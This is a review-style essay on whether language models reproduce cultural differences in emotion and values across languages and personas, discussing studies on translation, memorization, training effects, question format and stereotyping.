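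In *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang found a much clearer benefit from using the local language. According to MIT Sloan (2025), the business school where Lu works, they asked OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE the same questions in English and Chinese. Both models' answers were more interdependent and holistic in Chinese, with more attention to context and relationships, and more independent and analytic in English. MIT Sloan says these tendencies reflect values common in China and the United States.

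Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, object that the study used only two models and 4 to 12 items for each of its seven tasks. They wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of four experiments and tested eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. None of the experiments showed an overall effect of language. Language had a significant effect in 7 of the 32 combinations of model and experiment, when chance alone would produce one or two. Some models were therefore sensitive to language, but none consistently across tasks.

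This weakens the claim that language has a general effect, but it isn't an exact replication. Lu's team had not released its items, and Sun and Wang also made the models justify every answer, which could change the answers. In one experiment they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. If a Chinese prompt works by suggesting that the speaker is Chinese, it has little left to add once the English prompt says so too. (Sun and Wang report that the journal declined their comment, on the grounds that it did not fundamentally challenge the original conclusions.)

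Haslett and colleagues offer a better test of how language and persona together affect models' answers. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires on moral values, in English and Chinese, with a Chinese persona, an American persona or none. They standardized the ratings within each person and within each condition for each model, which removes any tendency to give higher ratings in one language. They then compared the models' answers with those of thousands of people in both countries.

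Their similarity measure runs from −1 to 1. Using the human group's language raised it by 0.017 on the first questionnaire and 0.042 on the second, and using the matching persona raised it by 0.014 and 0.038. Doing both raised it by little more than the sum of the separate increases. These effects are small. On the second questionnaire, models with no persona were about 0.30 closer to Americans than to Chinese people, even when they answered in the language of the group they were compared with.

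Models also differ in how sensitive they are to the language of the prompt. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports moderate differences between English and Chinese prompts for GPT and DeepSeek, and mostly insignificant differences for the other models. Sakai and colleagues found a significant benefit from local languages only for DeepSeek.

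The largest comparison covers norms for everyday behavior, such as laughing or flirting in various places. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four recent models to estimate how people in 90 societies had rated the acceptability of such behavior. They repeated 30 of the questions in the local language for 16 of the societies. With the local language, the correlation between the estimated and actual differences among societies was 0.04 to 0.12 higher, and the models' average error was up to 0.11 points lower on a six-point scale.

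Local languages also made the estimated differences between societies larger. In English they had been less than half the size of the human ones. But larger differences can be misleading, because each language may shift the ratings in its own way. If these shifts are unrelated to the societies' actual norms, the spread of the models' estimates across societies is

√(spread due to society² + spread due to language²).

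Suppose the real spread across societies is 0.6 points, and a model questioned in English has a spread of 0.3. If changing the language adds unrelated shifts with a spread of 0.3, the total rises to 0.42. The model's spread is now 71% of the real one instead of 50%, but its answers contain no more information about any of the societies.

Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by asking about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. In two of the models, the extra variation followed the real differences more closely than the English answers had, and in the other two it didn't. They also compared Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. A test of Mexican and Chilean personas has the same problem in Spanish, since the language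 alone doesn't show which country the speaker comes from.

This may help explain why Lu's results differ from those of Bhattacharyya and colleagues. Lu's Chinese prompts pointed fairly clearly to one country, and the language was the model's main clue to the speaker's culture. The Spanish prompts already named Mexico or Chile, so the language added little information and may have introduced errors. The studies also measured different things, so a model could give more interdependent answers about itself in Chinese and still be wrong about how strongly a Chilean would express pride after an exam.

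### Whether the emotion words mean the same thing

All these comparisons assume that the translated questions are about the same emotions. Researchers usually check this with back-translation, in which one person translates the questionnaire from English into Spanish and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. If "shame" becomes *vergüenza* and returns as "embarrassment," the Spanish question may be about a different emotion.

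Won and Hu used software to generate 32 translations of each question, translate each one back four times, and keep a version that stayed consistently close to the original. Similarity averaged 0.93 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, ranging from 0.88 for Japanese to 0.98 for Spanish.

Back-translation can miss differences between words that dictionaries treat as equivalent. "Frustration" translates to *frustración* and back to "frustration," so the translation appears perfect. But in English the word is close to "anger," while *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (Ries, Deas and McKeown, 2026) cites research that places its Spanish and French equivalents closer to sadness. The English word suggests someone ready to confront the problem, whereas *frustración* suggests someone more inclined to withdraw.

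This matters for Salvador's finding because anger and frustration are the only two negative disengaging emotions in the study. If *frustración* implies less self-assertion than "frustration" does, the Spanish questionnaire measured a milder form of disengagement, and part of the difference between Latin Americans and European Americans could come from the word. Comparing anger alone with guilt and shame would show how much the result depends on *frustración*.

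Jackson and colleagues (2019), whose work Ries and colleagues build on, studied such differences across 2,474 languages. They looked for colexification, in which one word expresses two related concepts. For example, French *femme* means both "woman" and "wife." The more languages use one word for two concepts, the closer the concepts are likely to be in meaning.

The researchers drew a network of 24 emotion concepts for each language family, with stronger links between concepts that more languages express with the same word. Pleasantness and intensity helped organize the network in every family, but the families also grouped emotions differently. The method is less useful for comparing English with Spanish, because both are Indo-European and share a network.

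Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips (2025) compared English and Korean directly in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*. Twenty-five translators independently translated 57 English emotion words into Korean. Their agreement averaged only 66.5%, so four more bilingual experts reviewed the translations, partly by back-translation. Then 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers rated the similarity of pairs of emotions from 0 to 100.

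The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.72. Kwon and colleagues take this to mean that 48% of the variation is not shared between the languages (1 − 0.72²). Some of that must be noise, because each pair received only about 15 ratings per language. If each group's averages had a reliability of 0.9, the correlation without noise would be 0.80 and the unshared variation 36%. English speakers, for example, saw guilt and shame as more alike than Korean speakers did, so a category that combines the two may suit an English questionnaire better than a Korean one.

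They also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to rate the same pairs in both languages.

| Correlation of the model's ratings with | English speakers | Korean speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English prompts | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, Korean prompts | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5, English prompts | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5, Korean prompts | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Prompting in Korean moved both models closer to Korean speakers, but they still matched English speakers better. A model that copied the English speakers' averages would correlate at 0.72 with the Koreans, and the two models prompted in Korean did only slightly better, at 0.75 and 0.77. The comparison may favor English a little, because the researchers chose the emotions in English and left out any that are specific to Korean.

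Ries and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion by examining the internal representations of three newer models, Qwen3 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They took the 200 most common emotion terms in each of four languages from a collection of personal stories. For each term, they averaged the model's representations of it in up to 20 stories, then measured how close these averages were to one another.

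The differences between languages were largely as expected from earlier research on people. The terms nearest to "frustrated" in English included "annoyed" and "angry" in all three models, whereas those nearest to *frustrado* included the Spanish words for "discouraged" and "distressed." The fit to Jackson's Indo-European network, relative to the network for the family that includes Chinese, was also better for English, French and Spanish than for Mandarin.

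These results are compatible with those for Korean. Ries and colleagues tested whether a model's languages differ from one another in the expected way, while Kwon and colleagues tested which group of people the model resembles more. A model can shift in the right direction when the language changes and still be closer to English speakers. The newer study also showed some sign of an English influence. For French and Spanish words, the models' internal representations matched pleasantness ratings of the English translations more closely than they matched native speakers' ratings of the original words.

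The methods also differ in how much context they give the model. The stories were written in each language, so they could provide some of the cultural meaning. If Spanish speakers use *frustrado* mostly in stories about giving up, the model's representation of the word will reflect that context. A questionnaire gives almost no context, so the model has to rely on the word's usual meaning.

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found internal features related to emotion in versions of Gemma and Llama. These features predicted how pleasant and intense people had rated words in English and Chinese. Some patterns appeared in both languages and others in only one. But guilt and anger are both unpleasant and can both be intense, so a model could get these two qualities right in every language and still confuse emotions that tie people together,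 such as guilt, with emotions that set them apart, such as anger.

Before comparing personas across languages, a researcher could therefore ask people and the model how similar *frustración* is to anger and to discouragement, and ask the same about "frustration" in English. If people and the model both place the Spanish word closer to discouragement, the model uses the word as people do, but the questionnaire doesn't measure quite the same emotion in the two languages. If only people place it there, the model is using the Spanish word with its English meaning, so its Chilean persona is rating a different emotion from the one Chileans rated.

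## What a match or a mismatch shows about the model

If a model matches the human findings by rating closeness further above pride when it answers as a Chilean than when it answers as an American, it may have learned how people in the two countries express emotion. But it could give the same ratings if it had only learned that Latin Americans have a reputation for warmth, or if its training text included Salvador's paper. A mismatch also has several possible explanations. The model may have learned too little about Chileans, or its training may favor warm answers whatever the persona. The form of the question or the human data could also be at fault.

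### Simulation, stereotype or memory

How far a match favors one explanation over another depends on how likely each explanation made it:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | simulation) / P(match | stereotype).

Suppose a model that simulates Chileans well has an 80% chance of portraying them as more expressive than Americans, and a model that only repeats a stereotype has a 75% chance. A match with the prediction then multiplies the odds in favor of simulation by only 1.07. If the prediction runs against the stereotype, the chances might be 80% and 10%, and a match would multiply the odds by eight.

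In Salvador's data, Latin Americans gave higher ratings than European Americans even to disengaging emotions such as pride and anger, although the usual contrast between individualistic and collectivistic cultures suggests the opposite. Of the six models that Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested, Gemini, Phi, Mistral and Qwen reproduced this result. But Gemini, Phi and Mistral also gave their American persona the higher ratings for engaging emotions, which contradicts both the human data and the usual contrast. Their match on disengaging emotions is therefore poor evidence that they simulated the two groups, though they evidently weren't relying on the usual contrast either.

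Memory of the study does not explain the six models' answers any better. Its abstract reports that European Americans favored emotions such as pride, but no model's ratings matched the prediction that this group expresses disengaging emotions more than engaging ones. If any model had learned the abstract, doing so had little effect on its ratings.

Memorization is a more serious concern with famous questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values and morality. Given only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, the models wrote sentences with an average similarity of 0.31 to the real item. A generic definition of the trait scores 0.32, so the average model showed little sign of having memorized the items. When the researchers hid an item's key word, the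 models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time.

The models also identified almost perfectly which trait each item measures, and the most advanced ones could answer so that their score came within 0.1 or 0.2 points of a requested one. Han and colleagues count this as contamination too, but anyone who understands "is talkative" can tell that it measures extraversion and that agreeing raises the score. These results are better evidence that models can work out what a questionnaire measures than that they have memorized it. Salvador's questionnaire is much less common online, but its questions name the emotions, so a model could still work out what it measures.

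### Telling the explanations apart

The table shows what to expect from a model under each explanation.

| Test | It simulates the group | It repeats a stereotype | It has memorized the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or unpublished human data | Matches | Matches where the stereotype is accurate | Has no advantage |
| Altered situations | Answers change as people's do | Answers stay close to the stereotype | Answers stay close to the published result |
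| Predictions against the stereotype | Matches | Fails | Matches if the paper reports them |
| Unused results from the same study | Matches | Matches where the stereotype is accurate | Matches only if it learned the details |

The best evidence that models can predict results they have never read comes from *AI Forecasting*, in which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments with 476 treatment effects. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies. According to a review cited in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), this was the only one of 53 studies that compared models' predictions with human ones on new scenarios. The experiments measured how Americans respond to different messages, so they don't show that a model can predict differences between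 countries. Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, warns that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding people.

Altering a situation can expose a model that relies on familiar wording. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short descriptions of good and bad behavior from earlier research and changed a few words in each so that the meaning changed. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him." They then asked 374 Americans and four models to rate how ethical the behavior was on a scale from −4 to 4.

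Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher for the original descriptions, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 for the altered ones. People's ratings changed by an average of 2.2 points, while GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.4. The ratings from Centaur, a model trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, changed by 1.25. People's rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.9 to 0.5, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.9 to −3.8.

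The high correlations for the original descriptions are less impressive than they look because all 30 descriptions were clearly good or clearly bad. A program that output only 1 for good and −1 for bad would have correlated with people at 0.99. Emotion questionnaires have the same weakness, because a model's ratings can correlate well with people's just by being higher for pleasant emotions after good news. Schröder and colleagues tested old models (the other two were GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B), and newer ones may well respond to the changed words.

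A researcher could change "You succeeded in an exam" in Salvador's questionnaire to "You succeeded in an exam that everyone passed." People would probably express less pride, but the researcher would need new ratings from each country to know how much less. If the researcher keeps those ratings private until the model has answered, the model cannot match them from memory.

The original study also contains results that the six-model test did not use, such as the Japanese participants' low ratings for positive emotions and stronger tendency toward guilt and shame. A model that had learned only that "collectivists express engaging emotions" would overstate closeness in its Japanese persona. Because these results are public, a match could still come from memorization, but the model would have to have memorized more than the study's main finding.

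### Does training for agreeable answers explain the American result?

In all six models, the European American persona expressed engaging emotions more than disengaging ones, the reverse of the human result. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tentatively connect this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce answers that people prefer. If people prefer friendly answers, the model may express closeness even when it imitates someone who would not. The researchers also suggest that the models' answers may reflect how desirable European Americans find good relationships rather than how strongly they express engaging emotions.

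The results partly fit this explanation. The models' error came mainly from closeness and friendliness, which suit a friendly assistant, and less from guilt and shame. But training that made every answer warmer should also have affected the Latin American personas, and in five of the six models the American persona still gave higher ratings for engaging emotions. Perhaps the training has a stronger effect in English, the language of the American persona's prompts. That would also fit the improvement the researchers saw when they questioned the Latin American personas in English.

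A direct test would compare the same model before and after this training. Let G be a persona's average rating for engaging emotions minus its average for disengaging ones. The effect of the training on the American persona is

G(American, after) − G(American, before),

and the researcher would calculate the same difference for the Chilean persona. If both differences are positive and equal, the training makes every persona warmer, but it doesn't explain why the American persona is warmer than the Chilean one. If G for the American persona is already positive before the training, the cause lies earlier. Each persona should answer in both languages, to check whether the effect is stronger in English.

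A model that has not had this training often continues a question instead of answering it, so a researcher can write the prompt as a completed questionnaire that breaks off just before the rating, then read off the probability p(r) of each number from 1 to 6. The researcher then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 and calculates the average rating, Σ r · p(r). The researcher should use the same method after the training, because a change of method could itself produce a difference in the ratings.

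Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not make this comparison, but other researchers have made similar ones with other questionnaires. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), models trained to follow instructions scored about half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness than models without that training, and about one standard deviation lower on neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and other unpleasant emotions.

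Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared four models before and after such training. After it, the models rated themselves higher on traits and values that benefit others in 11 of 12 comparisons. But when the researchers measured which replies to everyday questions each model was likely to produce, the corresponding scores rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. Agreeableness training is therefore a plausible cause of the American persona's high ratings, but a chatbot's messages might not show the same error.

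The training affects models differently. *Whose Norms?* (2026) measured whether models favor cultural norms or personal preferences when the two conflict. Training moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, toward personal preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward cultural norms.

Training a model to be an assistant may also do little to explain why models' answers vary so little. *Too Categorical to be Human* followed one model, Olmo 3 7B, through successive stages of training and had each version appraise emotional situations. From the earliest stage, the model's judgments within each emotion varied less than people's. Its judgments of different emotions were at first less separated than people's, and this separation changed most during a middle stage of training on reasoning-heavy data. The later training that turned the model into an assistant made it more certain of its final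 answers but hardly changed the variation or the separation.

Politeness about social groups is another possible cause. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews evidence that trained models often show less bias when a prompt names a group, but still show it when the prompt only hints at the group, for example through dialect. The American persona line names its ethnicity twice, which could make a model less likely to portray the person as proud or angry. A researcher could test this by replacing both mentions with details that hint at the ethnicity, such as a hometown and a school.

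### How much the form of the question matters

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) measured how much a model's apparent cultural values depend on the format of the questions. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered on four-point scales. Then they reversed the order of the options, or asked the models to answer with an option's text instead of its number.

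Neither change alters the meaning of a question, but each often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the countries. On Salvador's six-point scale, that would be 0.57 points.

In another experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. Asking for reasons before a model gave its rating shifted the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Results also changed when the model took the role of a job applicant or career coach instead of a hiring manager.

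These findings give strong reason to avoid statements such as "this model has Japanese values." They are less of a problem for a comparison between two personas. If reversing the scale raises both the Chilean and the American ratings by half a point, the gap between them stays the same. The format changes the gap only if it affects one persona more than the other, which is still unknown because the format experiments used no national personas. A researcher could check by running every persona in every format and seeing whether the same persona gets the higher rating each time.

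Khan and colleagues also had the models answer as people from each of the 15 countries. On average, the models' answers differed from people's answers 6.1 times as much as people's answers differed between countries. With an automatically optimized prompt, the ratio was 1.9.

Part of this distance may be unavoidable. A country's average answer usually lies between two options, whereas a model at a temperature of 0 nearly always picks the same option. A single German's answers would probably also be further from the German average than the French average is. It would be fairer to compare the models' whole response distributions with those of each country.

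In their last example, Khan and colleagues retested an earlier study's report that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. They reproduced a ranking of countries when the model had to prefer one side, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. A model that has to choose between guilt and pride may likewise show a preference that disappears once "equally" is an option.

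For cultural tests, they recommend that researchers publish their plans before collecting answers and look for formats that overturn their results.

The closest thing to a reply is a follow-up study. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, using 30 instructions that differed in tone and phrasing. For each model and question, they calculated

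noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) / spread between models.

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on a map of the world's values, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen 2.5 3B by only 0.11. All ten models that the researchers could place on the map were still in the half that emphasizes self-expression, as in earlier work, so the general direction was stable even though the exact positions varied.

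A test of personas can be reliable even when the ratio is high. The denominator is the spread between models, so when the models nearly agree, even a little noise produces a high ratio. Adding the two sources of noise also overstates their combined effect if they are independent. Two independent spreads of 0.6 combine to √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85, rather than 1.2. For Salvador's finding, a better denominator would be the gap between the human groups.

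### Whether a human questionnaire measures the same thing in a model

Psychologists use questionnaires because people's answers give some indication of how they behave elsewhere. Song and colleagues tested whether this also holds for eight open models. They gave each model two questionnaires about values and two about personality. They also used 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots or advice columns, each with five possible replies. A reply counted as expressing a value if people who held that value tended to find the reply close to their own thinking. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply.

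The two values questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the ranking based on the replies correlated with them at only 0.31 and 0.28. The two personality questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.77, but with the replies at 0.26 and 0.11. In contrast, people's questionnaire answers helped predict which replies they identified with.

One reason may be that the models can tell what the questionnaires measure. When asked whether an item measured a particular trait or value, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.83 out of 1 on questionnaire items but only 0.09 on the replies. Song and colleagues then rewrote the items to be less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. In the personality questionnaire, the intended trait then explained 24%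 of the variation in the ratings, down from 49%. The effect was weaker for the values questionnaire. Part of the apparent consistency in the models' personalities therefore comes from recognizing the topic of the items.

They also gave seven models personas that differed in sex, age, politics or education, and compared the resulting changes with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. On a scale from −1 (the opposite pattern) to 1 (the same pattern), changes on the longer values questionnaire averaged 0.60, while changes in the replies averaged −0.03. The questionnaire changes were also more than three times as large as the human differences, relative to how much the values varied within each profile.

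This is a reason to doubt that success on a persona test will carry over to conversation, and it adds to Contreras' evidence that models' self-ratings barely predict their behavior. But someone who asks for advice has not asked to see the persona's values, so a good reply might stay the same. The replies were also limited to five fixed options, and a model writing freely might express the persona in ways those options didn't allow.

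The purpose of Salvador's questionnaire is even more obvious than that of the ones Song and colleagues used, because its questions are directly about how strongly the person would express pride or guilt. A less direct version could include questions about whether the person would mention the exam result before anyone else did, or offer to help a friend who had failed. Researchers would first have to test the new questions on people in each country to show that the questions still measure pride and closeness.

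### What is known about newer models

The results for Salvador's finding come from the six models in the main test, which date from 2024 and 2025, and the results for Miyamoto's finding come from the five older models that Dudy and colleagues tested. A failure by Mistral 7B is weak evidence about a model released in late 2026.

*Too Categorical to be Human* includes newer models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Of the eight models tested, these two varied least within each emotion and separated the emotions most sharply. A simple program for identifying the emotion from the 17 judgments scored 0.26 out of 1 with people's judgments and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models'. In this respect, greater general ability had not made models more like people. But all the human participants lived in the United States, so the study cannot show whether newer models portray Chileans or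 Japanese people better than older ones did.

### Why the tests do not require feelings

Each prediction is that certain words in a prompt will make some ratings more likely than others, and a researcher can test this without knowing whether the model feels anything. The same model can answer as an American, a Mexican and a Chilean within minutes. If its ratings described its own feelings, replacing "Chile" with "Mexico" in the prompt would have to change how the model felt.

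Research on the inside of models also leaves open whether they have emotions. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found that models represent emotions in similar ways across texts in English and five other languages. Wu and colleagues changed the emotional tone of models' output by adjusting internal features related to emotion. But a model needs some representation of guilt to predict what a guilty character will do next, just as it needs some representation of rain to continue a story about a storm. Wu and colleagues write that models may capture the emotion in language without having emotions of their own.

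A mismatch between a model's outputs and the human findings is not evidence that the model lacks feelings. People have feelings and can still wrongly guess how Chileans would answer a questionnaire, and a model with feelings could make the same mistake.

### Whether models should reproduce group differences

A model that stands in for survey participants has to reproduce the differences between groups as well as the variation within them. It is less clear whether a chatbot that advises one person has to do the same.

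A chatbot that ignores culture still follows some default pattern, which may suit some users much better than others. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that a mental-health chatbot that always expresses engaging emotions could fail to acknowledge what users from individualistic cultures feel, or seem intrusive to people who expect more reserve. But they also reject using their results as a template for how AI should treat people from the cultures they studied.

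With such a template, the chatbot may respond to the national average instead of the person. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 people, including age, education and continent, and had the models predict each person's answers to 55 questions about values. Adding the profiles raised the average correlation between GPT-5.1's predictions and people's answers only from 0.58 to 0.61. For 81% of people, its predictions were closer to the typical answers of their demographic group than the person's own answers were. The answers of another randomly chosen group member would be closer than the person's own about 50% of the time.

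Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but a high figure does not mean the model reasoned badly. A program that predicted the group's typical answers for every member would score close to 100%. Those answers would often be the best guess if the program had only a person's profile, though it would be a mistake to treat them as knowledge of the individual.

Conversation can supply better information, but models may not use it well. When GPT-5.1 received a simulated conversation with the person instead of a profile, its predictions moved away from the group's typical answers (the 81% fell to 32%) but did not get closer to the person's. Their correlation with the person's answers fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, which is lower than with no information at all.

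For depression, one could propose that chatbots emphasize bodily symptoms with users from Eastern countries, and the clinical research that Sakai and colleagues review offers some support. The most widely accepted explanation for the cultural difference is that describing distress in physical terms is a safer way to seek help where mental illness carries a stigma. A chatbot that responds only to words such as "sad" might overlook a user who writes about exhaustion and headaches.

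The same research shows why the proposal would fail many people. In the study, 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13% of white Australians, so a chatbot that assumed such symptoms for every Malaysian Chinese user would be wrong for 40% of them. "Eastern countries" also includes Japan and India, where the figure may differ.

Nationality also becomes less informative once the person has said something. Suppose a user's first message mentions sadness and nothing physical. Suppose also that 70% of patients with mainly emotional complaints would write such a message, compared with 10% of those with mainly bodily complaints. The chance that the complaint is mainly bodily then falls from 60% to 18% for the Malaysian Chinese user and from 13% to 2% for the Australian user. The gap shrinks from 47 percentage points to about 16.

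A chatbot can use the clinical finding without guessing from nationality, by asking every user about both mood and physical symptoms. It would then notice exhaustion in an Australian as well as a Malaysian. It should also ask every user about suicidal thoughts, because someone who finds it safer to talk about headaches may not mention suicidal thoughts unprompted.
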